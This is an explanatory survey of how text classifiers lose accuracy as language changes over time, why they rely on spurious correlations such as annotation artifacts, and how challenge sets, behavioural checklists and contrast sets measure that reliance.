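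Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues released their topic and genre test sets only on request, so a model is unlikely to have memorized the labels, but it may still have been trained on text that resembles the speeches and web pages in them. The same is true of fine-tuned classifiers, since T5 and RoBERTa were trained on large amounts of web text before they were fine-tuned on Amazon reviews. They lose accuracy on tweets more because the labelled examples were narrow than because tweets were unfamiliar.

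A prompted model therefore has no fixed starting point from which to measure lost accuracy, so its accuracy on each source of interest is a more useful figure than a drop. Yuan and colleagues regard only the passage of time as a confirmed shift for such models, because text written after the training data was collected cannot have been in it.

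## How quickly does accuracy fall as language and events change?

Some text classifiers lose only a few points of accuracy over many years, but at least one became worse than guessing within a year. To measure this decline, researchers need dated texts so they can train a classifier on older ones and test it on newer ones. The usual random split of a dataset mixes old and new texts in both sets.

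### Why a random split hides the change

Developers usually set aside a random part of a dataset for testing. Suppose the dataset covers twelve months, with equally many texts from each, and let $P_t$ be the distribution of texts and labels in month $t$. The training and test examples then both come from the mixture $\frac{1}{12}\sum_{t=1}^{12} P_t$, but the deployed classifier is applied to texts from $P_{13}$. If a scandal in March produced 1,000 comments and the developer trains on 80% of the data, about 800 of those comments go into the training set and 200 into the test set. Names and slogans learned from the training comments can then help the classifier label the test comments correctly, but they will be different in the next scandal.

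A chronological split avoids this by training on everything before a chosen date and testing on everything after it. Scores can be much lower than on a random split. *SEROA* (2026) tested three classifiers that identify the type of online service from encrypted network traffic, not text. All three had macro-F1 scores above 90% on a random split and about 75% on a chronological one. (Macro-F1 combines precision with the share of cases caught and gives every label equal weight.) *Latent States in Neural Networks* (Guan, 2026) cites earlier work by Stepanova and Ross on Reddit misinformation, in which classifiers also did worse on later posts than on a random split, mostly on the rarer labels.

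With a single chronological split, we can't tell whether accuracy fell because the classifier is outdated or because the test period is harder. We need several training periods and several test periods to separate these causes.

### Reading a temporal drift matrix

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, arrange such results in a *temporal drift matrix*. The entry $M_{ij}$ is the score of a classifier trained on all data up to period $i$ and tested on period $j$. Here is an invented example, with accuracy in percent:

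| Trained up to | Tested on 2022 | Tested on 2023 | Tested on 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 90 | 82 | 80 |
| 2023 | 90 | 84 | 83 |
| 2024 | 89 | 84 | 88 |

The diagonal (90, 84, 88) holds the scores on held-out text from the last training period. Cells to its right are tests on later periods, and cells to its left are tests on earlier ones. In the top row, the 2022 classifier loses 8 points in its first year. But even a classifier trained on 2023 text scores only 84% on that year, so 6 of those 8 points are lost because the 2023 text is harder to classify. In 2024 the 2022 classifier scores 80% and an up-to-date one scores 88%, and this 8-point gap is a much better estimate of how much accuracy the older classifier has lost because of its age.

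Holzinger and Colletti summarize a matrix by its *decay*, the average of the diagonal minus the average of the future cells. In the example, decay is 87.3 − 81.7, or about 5.7 points. This figure is convenient, but it mixes the effect of age with differences in difficulty between years, because later years count for more among the future cells than on the diagonal.

Comparing down a column is also flawed because the later classifiers had more training data. Liu, Han and Huang (2025) removed this flaw in *Examining and Adapting Time for Multilingual Classification via Mixture of Temporal Experts* by training each classifier on a single period and cutting all periods to the same size. They predicted star ratings from Trustpilot reviews in four languages, with four periods each, and compared every classifier with one trained on the test period. Losses generally grew with the time between training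 and test periods. For classifiers trained on the first period and tested on the last, losses exceeded 3% in English, French and Danish. The English and French reviews span only 2011 to 2014.

### Distance in years

The most systematic evidence that distance in time matters comes from language models, not classifiers. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, took three large collections of web text that begin in 2013 and pretrained a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year of each collection. If $L(s,t)$ is the loss on text from year $t$ of the model trained on year $s$, the excess loss is

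$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t).$$

Excess loss again compares results down a column, but with the difficulty of the test year subtracted. It was smallest between neighbouring years and grew smoothly with the gap. It was also larger when the model was older than the text than when the model was newer. A likely reason is that text from 2022 still includes writing about 2015, but not the other way round. These losses measure next-word prediction, though, and a classifier can be unaffected by many changes in wording that make the next word harder to predict.

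Thomas and colleagues also tested existing models on 12 dated datasets, including patents, medical abstracts, court decisions and descriptions of software vulnerabilities. Scores changed from year to year in both directions. On more recent data, two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse at matching citations to the papers cited but better at answering questions about news articles. The news articles end in 2020, years before the models' release, so the news trend can't come from the models going out of date. More recent articles may have been easier, or the training data may have covered them better.

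Old test results were a poor guide to future ones across the 12 datasets. For 19 open-weight models (counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately), predicting a model's score from its score the year before gave an average error of 2.0 points. Predicting it from the average of all earlier years, which is roughly what an undated benchmark reports, gave an average error of 3.1 points. The worst case was a task from Wild-Time, a 2022 benchmark for change over time, that assigns arXiv papers to subject categories. Llama-3.1-70B had the best past average in all 11 years tested, but Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning was the best model in 10 of them.

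### Fast and slow tasks, and frozen encoders

How quickly performance falls can depend on the task, even when the papers come from the same archive. According to Holzinger and Colletti, Wild-Time reported a loss of roughly 20% on its arXiv task, and training methods designed for new distributions did little to reduce it. In the version that Thomas and colleagues used, models must choose among 172 categories from the title alone. Holzinger and Colletti built an easier task, with seven categories and with abstracts as well as titles. On papers from 2000 to 2025, most of their models lost only about 3 points of AUC, from around 97 or 98 out of 100.

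Even that small loss may be mostly because papers from later years are harder to classify. One of their models, trained on papers up to 2016, scored 98.7 on that year and averaged 96.5 on later ones. The same design trained up to 2024 also scored 96.5 on its own final year. AUC can also understate the loss, because it depends only on how a classifier ranks papers and doesn't fall just because some categories become more or less common.

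Their second text task, predicting star ratings from Amazon reviews written between 2014 and 2023, showed clearer signs that performance declines over time. They measured the squared error in stars, averaged so that each rating counts equally. They compared several kinds of network. For some, they trained only a linear layer on the output of a *frozen pretrained encoder*, a language model whose parameters stay fixed. For the others, they trained a larger network on top of frozen word vectors from RoBERTa.

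| Model | Amazon error, same period | Amazon error, later periods | Increase | Loss of AUC on arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Transformer | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.090 | 2.9 |
| Recurrent network (BiLSTM) | 0.696 | 0.824 | 0.128 | 2.9 |
| Network that ignores word order | 0.766 | 0.841 | 0.075 | 3.4 |
| DeBERTa-v3, frozen | 0.806 | 0.849 | 0.043 | 6.5 |
| RoBERTa, frozen | 0.856 | 0.944 | 0.088 | 3.6 |
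| ModernBERT, frozen | 1.022 | 1.086 | 0.064 | 2.5 |

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that models which fit their own period most closely degrade fastest, and that frozen encoders are steadier. The increases in error on Amazon roughly support this. But the small Transformer still had the lowest error on later reviews, which matters more to an operator than how much its error grew. Among classifiers trained only on reviews from early 2014, however, the recurrent networks started slightly ahead of the networks that ignore word order and ended up behind them. Frozen encoders are also not steadier on every task. DeBERTa-v3 degraded least on Amazon but was one of the two worst on arXiv, along with ELECTRA, which uses the same pretraining method.

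The study's design limits what it can show about ordinary classifiers. None of the text models was a fully fine-tuned encoder, the kind most common in practice. RoBERTa also dates from 2019, so a classifier "trained up to 2008" on its word vectors benefits from text written in the following decade. A real classifier from 2008 would probably have lost accuracy faster.

### A year on Stack Exchange

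The fastest decline comes from a side experiment in *From Competition to Collaboration* (Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat, 2026), a paper about cooperation between AI companies and online forums. The researchers fine-tuned BERT to predict which questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, would attract many views, labelling the top 40% by views as positive and the bottom 40% as negative. They trained it on questions from late April to late July 2024 and tested it every week for the following year.

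Without retraining, the classifier's AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 in 52 weeks. At 0.45, it ranks a popular question above an unpopular one only 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Reversing its scores would give 0.55, but nobody would know to reverse them without new view counts.

For the AUC to fall clearly below 0.5, some of the features that the classifier relied on must have come to predict the opposite. If they had merely stopped being informative, the AUC would have settled near 0.5. Perhaps questions about a common programming library drew many readers in 2024, and a year later those readers were asking a chatbot instead. Fono and colleagues don't test this explanation or any other. Among the sample questions they print, all ten with many views date from May 2025 and all ten with few views date from September 2024, so overall viewing levels, or the way the researchers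 normalized them, probably changed as well.

A second version of the classifier, retrained every 13 weeks on all the data so far, mostly stayed between 0.65 and 0.70, with peaks of about 0.80 in the weeks of retraining. If the training data included those weeks, the peaks are too high. The first classifier lost about 0.006 per week on average. At that rate, a classifier starting at 0.76 would still be at 0.68 after 13 weeks. The retrained classifier was mostly at or below that level, which suggests that much of the loss comes soon after training and that quarterly retraining was too infrequent for this task.

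### What retraining repairs

"Retraining" can mean either fine-tuning the classifier on recent labelled examples or continuing to pretrain the underlying language model on recent unlabelled text, which is far cheaper to collect. Which of the two helps depends on what has changed.

| What changed | Example | Recent unlabelled text | Recent labelled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | Names of new software tools | Helps | Helps |
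| Changed meanings | A term of praise becomes a complaint | Helps in part | Helps |
| New topics | Reviews of a new kind of product | Helps in part | Helps |
| Labelling rules | An archive reorganizes its categories | No help | Helps, if old labels are converted or dropped |
| Behaviour of users | Readers lose interest in a subject | No help | Helps until behaviour changes again |

The table is inferred from what each kind of training can learn, because none of these studies measured the causes separately. Continued pretraining can teach a model that a new word is used like an older one, and the classifier may then treat the two alike. It can't teach the model that a moderator now removes comments that used to be allowed, because the text doesn't show that decision. Old labels can even do harm when the labeling rules change. The arXiv categories changed during the period that Wild-Time covers,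 and Thomas and colleagues had to restore three former category codes so that the models' answers would match the dataset's labels. If a classifier's training data mixed old and new codes, similar papers would have contradictory labels.

The main cause of distribution shift can change over time. According to *Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation* (2026), evolving practices, changing conventions and shifts in disease prevalence can each dominate in clinical and legal documents at different times. Change can also affect only one label. In *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026), a detector of AI-generated text trained on data from 2010 grew steadily worse on human writing up to 2020, mistaking more of it for AI-generated text, while its scores for text that was AI-generated stayed fairly stable.

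When the number of labels is fixed, recent ones can be more useful than older ones. Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to identify the root cause of software vulnerabilities, using either examples from the latest year alone or the same number from all earlier years. Training on the latest year gave better results on the following year in all 20 comparisons, by an average of 2.63 points. Because the experiment held the number of examples constant, it doesn't show that an operator who already has old labels should discard them.

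Their evidence for continued pretraining is less direct. Text from the latest year was always the best choice for medical abstracts, but in only 12 of 18 cases for arXiv papers. They again measured how well the model predicted text, not how well it classified it.

Recent labels often arrive late, but training on the old classifier's labels for new texts can reduce performance. When Liu and colleagues did this with the Trustpilot reviews, macro-F1 fell by 3 to 8 points in three of the four languages. Their own method, which also needs no new labels, sends each text to sub-networks that specialize in similar training texts and gives them the new text's distance from those texts as an input. This raised macro-F1 by 3 to 13 points over the unadapted classifier, although the best result, in English, was only 53.

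Change can come in steps as well as gradually. Guan trained separate classifiers on 56 consecutive 90-day windows of Yelp reviews and 35 windows of 60 days from Reddit, then used the classifiers' parameters to divide each timeline into phases. Classifiers did better on other windows from their own phase than on equally distant windows from another phase. The effect was weaker for Yelp, where the mix of labels was more stable. A fixed retraining schedule suits a steady decline, but if changes come in steps, quarterly retraining wastes effort during a quiet phase and can leave a classifier outdated for up to three months after a sudden change.

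## Why do classifiers rely on spurious correlations?

Most datasets contain many spurious correlations, and using them lowers a classifier's training loss. Researchers have studied them most closely in natural language inference (NLI), where a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair "entailment" (the hypothesis follows from the premise), "contradiction" or "neutral".

### Clues that annotators leave behind

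For SNLI, a large natural language inference (NLI) dataset, crowd workers read an image caption (the premise) and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one definitely not true. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the words and word pairs of the hypotheses. Without the premises, it still labeled 67.0% of SNLI and 53.9% of MNLI correctly, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

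The workers had found quick ways to write hypotheses. To contradict a caption, they added "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. They replaced "dog" with "animal" to write an entailment, and added a purpose or a cause to write a neutral sentence. The instructions probably encouraged this, since their sample answers for a caption about two running dogs included "There are animals outdoors" and puppies running "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns *annotation artifacts*. Each one is rare, and none of the five words most strongly tied to contradiction in SNLI occurs in more than 3.2% of the contradictions, so the 67% comes from many small clues. Clinical text also contains artifacts. In *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021), a classifier that read only the hypotheses identified 73% of the contradictions in a medical NLI dataset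 with three equally common labels.

A dataset can contain clues that a given model doesn't use. To check whether models use them, Gururangan and colleagues called a test example "easy" if the hypothesis-only classifier got it right and "hard" if not. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. Their conclusion that such models rely heavily on these clues seems too strong, because a model that used only the same clues in the same way would get every hard example wrong. This model also used other information, and the hard examples may be harder for reasons unrelated to the clues.

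Negation illustrates why training does so little to discourage a shortcut. In the MNLI training set used in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), only 1,521 of 206,175 examples are entailments that contain "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". A network that treats these words as a sign of contradiction gets those entailments wrong, but they make up less than 1% of the training set. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation correlates with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text that people produce under more natural conditions.

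### Three ways a correlation arises

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) builds on *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) and distinguishes three mechanisms.

A *label-generated feature* arises when a label prompts a writing habit that puts a particular word in the text. The SNLI workers knew which label they had to write for, and being asked for a "contradiction" led some of them to write "sleeping". Other writers, or the same writers with other instructions, would use different words.

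In *confounding*, a third factor influences both the label and the feature. Suppose a classifier has to predict whether shoppers will vote a review helpful. Veitch and colleagues imagine that people who review books are more upbeat than people who review clothes, and that book reviews also get more helpful votes (helpful votes ← type of product → upbeat wording). The classifier can then learn to treat upbeat reviews as helpful, but this rule will work less well on a site that sells only clothes.

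*Selection* can create a correlation when the label and the feature both affect which examples enter the dataset (rating → inclusion ← genre), even if neither causes the other and they have no common cause. Suppose a developer keeps only films with at least 100 reviews, and horror films seldom get that many unless they are good. Of 1,000 horror films, half of them good, 200 good ones and 20 bad ones pass the threshold. Then 91% of the horror films in the dataset are good, compared with 50% of all horror films. If romantic comedies pass regardless of quality, words like "haunted" predict a high rating in the dataset, but not when the classifier has to rate all films.

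Veitch and colleagues found that a training penalty meant to reduce reliance on a spurious correlation can suit one causal structure but fail under another, or throw away useful information. They leave it to the analyst to decide whether a correlation is harmful, since using genre to predict a rating may be reasonable in some applications.

### When the shortcut is the better predictor

A small example shows how sound statistics can lead to a bad classifier. Let two labels be equally common. A shortcut token agrees with the label in 90% of texts, and the genuine signal, the part of the text that bears on the task, agrees in 80%. Given the label, the two are independent. By Bayes' rule their log-odds add up:

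$$\ln\frac{P(y=1\mid \text{token},\text{signal})}{P(y=0\mid \text{token},\text{signal})} = \pm\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \pm \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \pm 2.20 \pm 1.39,$$

where each sign is positive if that feature points to label 1. The token has the larger term, so the optimal classifier follows the token whenever the two disagree. The genuine signal never changes its answer, only its confidence. Now let the correlation reverse, so that the token agrees with the label in 10% of texts.

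| | Share of training texts | Classifier's confidence | Share after reversal | Right after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token and signal agree | 74% | 97% | 26% | 31% |
| Token and signal disagree | 26% | 69% | 74% | 3% |
| All texts | 100% | 90% | 100% | 10% |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 10%, while a classifier that ignored the token would score 80% before and after the shift. The classifier's stated confidence does not reveal the drop, because it stays at 97% even though most of the answers are now wrong.

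Nothing in empirical risk minimization (ERM) favors the safer classifier, which ignores the token, because adding the token to the genuine signal cuts the lowest achievable average loss on the training distribution from 0.50 to 0.25. More data from the same source would only give a more precise estimate of the token's 90% agreement with the label.

Grunenwald and colleagues built a similar example with real text. They took Amazon book reviews labelled helpful or unhelpful and flipped 20% of the labels at random, which limited how well the content could predict them. Then they inserted "moon" or "sun" before common words such as "the" and "of", so that the word matched the label 70% of the time in one half of the training data and 90% in the other. A classifier trained with ERM scored 81.4% on held-out reviews of the same kind, but 11.7% on reviews where the inserted word always matched the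 wrong label.

How far accuracy fell depended on the strength of the genuine signal, as expected from the log-odds. In related runs with the inserted word reversed, accuracy was 41% when no labels were flipped, 25% when 10% were, and 6% when 25% were. Selection caused a similar drop without any inserted words. In plot descriptions where most romances were long and most thrillers short, accuracy fell from 79.4% to 20.9% on short romances and long thrillers.

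These shortcuts are artificial, but the same pattern appeared with gender and profession in real biographies. Grunenwald and colleagues resampled the biographies so that nearly everyone in each profession was of its majority gender, which a classifier can infer from names and pronouns. They also flipped a quarter of the training labels and tested only on people of the minority gender in their profession. Classifiers trained with ERM scored an average of 28.3% on five pairs of similar professions, such as attorney and paralegal, and 58.4% on five dissimilar pairs, such as rapper and nurse, presumably because the text of the dissimilar pairs offered better evidence than gender.

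Classifiers can learn shortcuts from features that are rare in the training data. In one experiment, researchers put Morgan Freeman's name into positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly into negative ones, with such names in only 5% of the training reviews. The classifier got 75.9% of unaltered test reviews right. With a name added, it got 87.0% right when the sentiment associated with that name in training matched the review's, and 57.4% when it didn't. An actor's name can evidently change the prediction when a review's wording leaves the sentiment unclear.

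The researchers ran all these experiments to test invariant risk minimization, a training method that tries to discard features whose link to the label varies between environments. They trained only a linear layer on a frozen encoder. Full fine-tuning might extract a stronger genuine signal or fit the shortcut more closely.

### Should any single word predict the label?

So far "spurious" has meant a correlation that doesn't belong to the task, without a criterion for what belongs. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill et al., 2021) proposes a strict one for tasks it calls *competency problems*, where every correlation between a single feature and the label counts as spurious. In such a task, $p(y \mid x_i)$ is uniform for every feature $x_i$, such as a word, so no single feature carries any information about the label. Even "amazing" should not by itself predict a positive review, because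 it can follow "not" or be sarcastic, and a competent reader judges the whole sentence.

They model biased data collection as rejection. A person draws texts from an unbiased pool but discards a negative text containing "amazing" with probability $r$. Of the texts with "amazing" that remain, the positive share is

$$\frac{1}{1+(1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

Discarding about one such negative text in five is enough to raise it from 50% to 56%. To detect the bias, Gardner and colleagues compare the observed share $\hat p$ with the expected share $p_0$ over the word's $n$ appearances:

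$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

If a word appears in 1,000 texts and 560 of them are positive, $z = 0.06/0.0158 = 3.8$. A single word would reach that by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. But SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so a couple could reach 3.8 by chance, and Gardner and colleagues correct for this by raising the significance threshold to about 5. If the word appeared in 10,000 texts and 56% were still positive, $z$ would be 12. Larger datasets therefore reveal more artifacts, and collecting more text by the same procedure doesn't remove them.

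On SNLI, the test flags far more words than earlier methods did, including common words such as "for" and "to", which are associated with neutral hypotheses. Such words do seem to influence models. Gardner and colleagues tested a classifier fine-tuned on SNLI by giving it single-word inputs, with the other sentence left empty. Depending on the label, its predicted probability was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the highest $z$ for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. Single-word inputs are very unnatural, as they acknowledge, so the effect in a real sentence may differ.

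The obvious objection to the strict definition is that many words predict a label because of what they mean. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses the example "the pizza was amazing", supposing that both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews. The review stays positive if "movie" replaces "pizza", but not if "greasy" replaces "amazing". It is also much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. Yet the strict definition treats both correlations the same way.

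Eisenstein also shows that the strict condition almost never holds, even with unbiased annotators. In his toy grammar, each review combines a verb ("was" or "wasn't") with an adjective ("great" or "disappointing"). For neither word to predict the sentiment on its own, half of all happy customers would have to write "wasn't disappointing", and half of all unhappy customers would have to write "wasn't great".

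In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) offer two measures for sorting the flagged words. A feature's *probability of necessity* is the chance that the label would change if the feature were replaced. Its *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature to a text with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, and a classifier should ignore it. The word "not" in "The differential will not grow" has high necessity and low sufficiency. Without it there may be no contradiction, so even a perfect reader has to use it, but a classifier that relies on it alone is making a mistake.

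Gardner and colleagues anticipate much of this. They grant that exploiting "amazing" is useful if the goal is to classify film reviews accurately, and object to it only if the goal is a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. Their reply also has a practical side, since how often people negate or mock varies between sources, and a classifier that treats "amazing" as sufficient evidence of praise will lose accuracy where sarcasm is common. Still, for someone who has to run a classifier, the definition labels too many correlations as spurious. The $z$-statistic is better used to list correlations that might be spurious, which a person who knows the task then has to sort.

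Removing every suspect correlation from the data isn't feasible. If a developer deletes all contradictions containing "no", the word signals the other two labels, as Gururangan and colleagues point out. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a training set of four texts, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A classifier can still memorize the pairs and misread "not very good". Balancing pairs of words moves the problem to triples, and balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text leaves nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky add that readers need default assumptions, such as that people like getting gifts, because most texts don't state their context.

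### A preference for simple features

In the 90/80 example, the classifier used the token because the token predicted the label better than the genuine signal did. Neural networks can also learn a shortcut instead of the genuine signal when the shortcut is simpler, even if it predicts no better. This tendency is called *simplicity bias*.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to rely on the simplest predictive features, on synthetic data with several features that could each predict the label on their own. For the simplest feature, a single threshold separated the two labels. For the others, the labels alternated across five bands, so a classifier needed several thresholds. When the researchers randomized the simple feature after training, AUC fell to 0.5, the level of random guessing. When they randomized all the complex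 features instead, AUC stayed at 1.0. The networks had ignored the complex features, and adding more of them made no difference. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later defined simplicity bias rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

Classifiers probably rely on spurious correlations partly because training has little further effect on examples that a simple feature already classifies well. For a classifier with score $z$ and label $y$ (0 or 1), the derivative of the loss with respect to the score is $\sigma(z) - y$, which is close to zero for any example that the network already classifies confidently and correctly. In NLI, detecting "never" in one sentence is simpler than comparing two sentences, so the network may learn to do that first, and the examples it then classifies correctly would provide a smaller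 gradient for learning the comparison.

Simplicity bias often helps, since simple rules tend to generalize. But it can do harm even when the data contains no obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that a network trained on balanced data can perform worse on one group merely because that group's examples are more complex for the network.

Much of this evidence comes from synthetic data and images, and pretraining may change which features are simple for a text model to learn. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports that in MNLI the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present. Yet of two models trained on MNLI, BERT relied on surface cues for contradiction that RoBERTa did not use. RoBERTa's longer pretraining is a likely reason.

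### Shortcuts in prompted models

A prompted classifier can pick up shortcuts from the examples in its prompt. If every positive example is long, the model may label long inputs positive. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, found that models tended to exploit such shortcuts, and that larger models were more likely to do so. Presumably, a model that is better at finding patterns in a prompt is also better at finding spurious ones. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), which mainly tested NLI, concluded that adding examples to the prompt was not enough to prevent shortcuts and suggested that having the model write out its reasoning might help.

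Reasoning steps don't help if training has rewarded the shortcut. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) trained a model that reasons in internal vectors instead of written words, using question-answering texts with a planted cue to the right answer. The model scored nearly 100% when the cue favoured the right answer and nearly 0% when it favoured a wrong one. On the original questions, with no cue, it scored 13%, compared with just over 60% for a model trained without the cue. The paper attributes the failure to the internal vectors because errors caused by the cue rose from 20% to nearly 100% when training introduced the vectors. But by then the model had also seen the cue for longer.

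A prompt's wording can affect a model's output in ways unrelated to its meaning. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) searched for prompts unrelated to the task and found some that matched or beat ordinary instructions on reasoning and question-answering benchmarks. Others made models keep choosing the first option or give wrong answers. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the leading commercial systems.

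Earlier training is another source of spurious correlations. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models link grammatical patterns to subject areas and do worse when a familiar pattern appears in a different subject. The paper did not test reasoning models, and it calls its results on GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because outsiders can't confirm that these models trained on the instruction data in question. Without the training data, outsiders also can't count words and labels as Gardner and colleagues did, so they can find shortcuts only by testing how the model behaves.

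## How can reliance on a spurious correlation be measured?

A classifier may not use every spurious correlation in its training data, and its accuracy on held-out text can't show which ones it uses, because the same correlations hold in that text. Researchers therefore collect texts in which relying on the suspected correlation would lead to the wrong label, or they edit texts and see how the prediction changes.

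### Challenge sets

A *challenge set* consists of examples chosen to expose a particular weakness. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a well-known one called HANS for natural language inference (NLI). The researchers suspected that classifiers answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis only uses words from the premise, and they tested three versions of this rule.

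| Suspected rule: a premise entails... | Example where the rule fails | MNLI examples that support / contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| any sentence made of its words (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 2,158 / 261 |
| any unbroken run of its words (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 1,274 / 72 |
| any complete phrase or clause in it (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 1,004 / 58 |

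Training on MNLI does little to discourage these rules. Of the 261 training examples that contradict the overlap rule, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis (for example, the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care"). A classifier can label those correctly by using a second shortcut, which is to treat the negation as a sign of contradiction.

For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 examples from each template. They combined nouns and verbs so that every sentence was plausible, so a classifier could not find the answer by rejecting absurd hypotheses. Every verb they used appears at least 50 times in MNLI in each construction the templates needed.

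A BERT classifier that scored 84% on MNLI got 95% to 99% right on the HANS examples where the rules give the correct answer. On the examples where the rules fail, it got 16% right for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Difficult sentences could also produce low scores, so McCoy and colleagues tested people. Crowd workers averaged 76%, with 75% on the entailments and 77% on the rest, and three linguists averaged 97%. The workers made plenty of mistakes, but not in one direction as BERT did. (These figures exclude more than half of the workers, who had failed simple check questions.)

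Every HANS hypothesis uses only words from its premise, so the results can't show whether a classifier relies on this overlap or answers "entailment" to short, formulaic sentences for some other reason. Li and colleagues point out that examples made from templates differ from ordinary text in style as well as in the correlation being tested.

BERT scored almost 100% on every part of HANS after McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples, about 8% of the size of MNLI, to its training data, so its earlier failure doesn't mean it was incapable of the task. But some of the improvement came from learning the templates. When they left out the templates for passive sentences that entail the hypothesis, BERT got none of those sentences right. On another team's test of comparisons, accuracy on examples where word overlap suggests the wrong answer rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but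 only from 26% to 33% for long ones. A high HANS score is therefore weak evidence that the model has stopped using a shortcut if its training data contained similar examples.

Scores on HANS also vary between training runs and between the rules being tested. When Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT three times on MNLI, it averaged 9.5% on the cases where the overlap rule fails, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. RoBERTa averaged 80.5% on the same cases, but only 30% where the subsequence rule fails and 41% where the constituent rule fails.

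A challenge set covers only the shortcuts its makers thought of. HANS can't show, for example, whether a classifier associates long hypotheses with the label "neutral".

### Behavioural checklists

Testers can cover more shortcuts by working through a list of possible failures. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) proposed CheckList, a method that lists abilities such as handling negation, names and typos and suggests up to three types of test for each. A *minimum functionality test* uses simple sentences with known labels, usually generated from templates. An *invariance test* changes something that shouldn't matter, such as a place name, and checks that the prediction stays the same. A *directional expectation test* makes a change that should push the prediction one way. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet about an airline shouldn't make the predicted sentiment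 more positive.

Invariance tests bear most directly on spurious correlations, and they need no labels. Ribeiro and colleagues ran all three types on commercial sentiment classifiers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in late 2019, and on BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on film reviews. These are some of the failure rates, in percent:

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
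| Replace a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Replace neutral words | 9.4 | 16.2 | 12.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "The company is Australian" (neutral) | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |

A failure rate has to be compared with a baseline, because any edit can change a prediction that was close to the decision boundary. Google's classifier changed its prediction about twice as often when a place name was replaced as when a typo was added, which suggests that place names influenced its predictions. BERT changed its prediction less often when a place name was replaced than when neutral words were, so its 7.6% failure rate for place names is poor evidence that it relied on them.

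A model can fail a minimum functionality test without relying on a shortcut. The two fine-tuned models did badly on neutral statements because their training data had only positive and negative labels. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a prediction as neutral if the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds, and training on two labels does little to produce probabilities in that range.

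In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it, though they still had to think of each test.

### Contrast sets

A *contrast set* can test for reliance on a shortcut that nobody has identified in advance. An expert edits a test example slightly so that its correct label changes. Any cues a shortcut could use in the unedited words remain, but they now accompany a different label.

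*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) presents contrast sets for ten datasets, made mostly with the help of the datasets' creators. In one film review, the editor changed a failure to connect with the audience into a deep connection but kept the film, the director's name and much of the phrasing. The editors generally didn't see any model's predictions, so that their edits wouldn't target one model's quirks. Li and colleagues describe an earlier dataset, c-IMDB, for which annotators similarly rewrote film reviews to carry the opposite label while keeping most of the text.

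The main measure is *contrast consistency*, the share of sets in which the classifier labels the original and every edited version correctly. On IMDb film reviews, BERT scored 93.8% on the original test reviews and 84.2% on the edited ones, and its consistency was 77.8%. People scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited reviews, so the edits hadn't made the reviews harder to judge.

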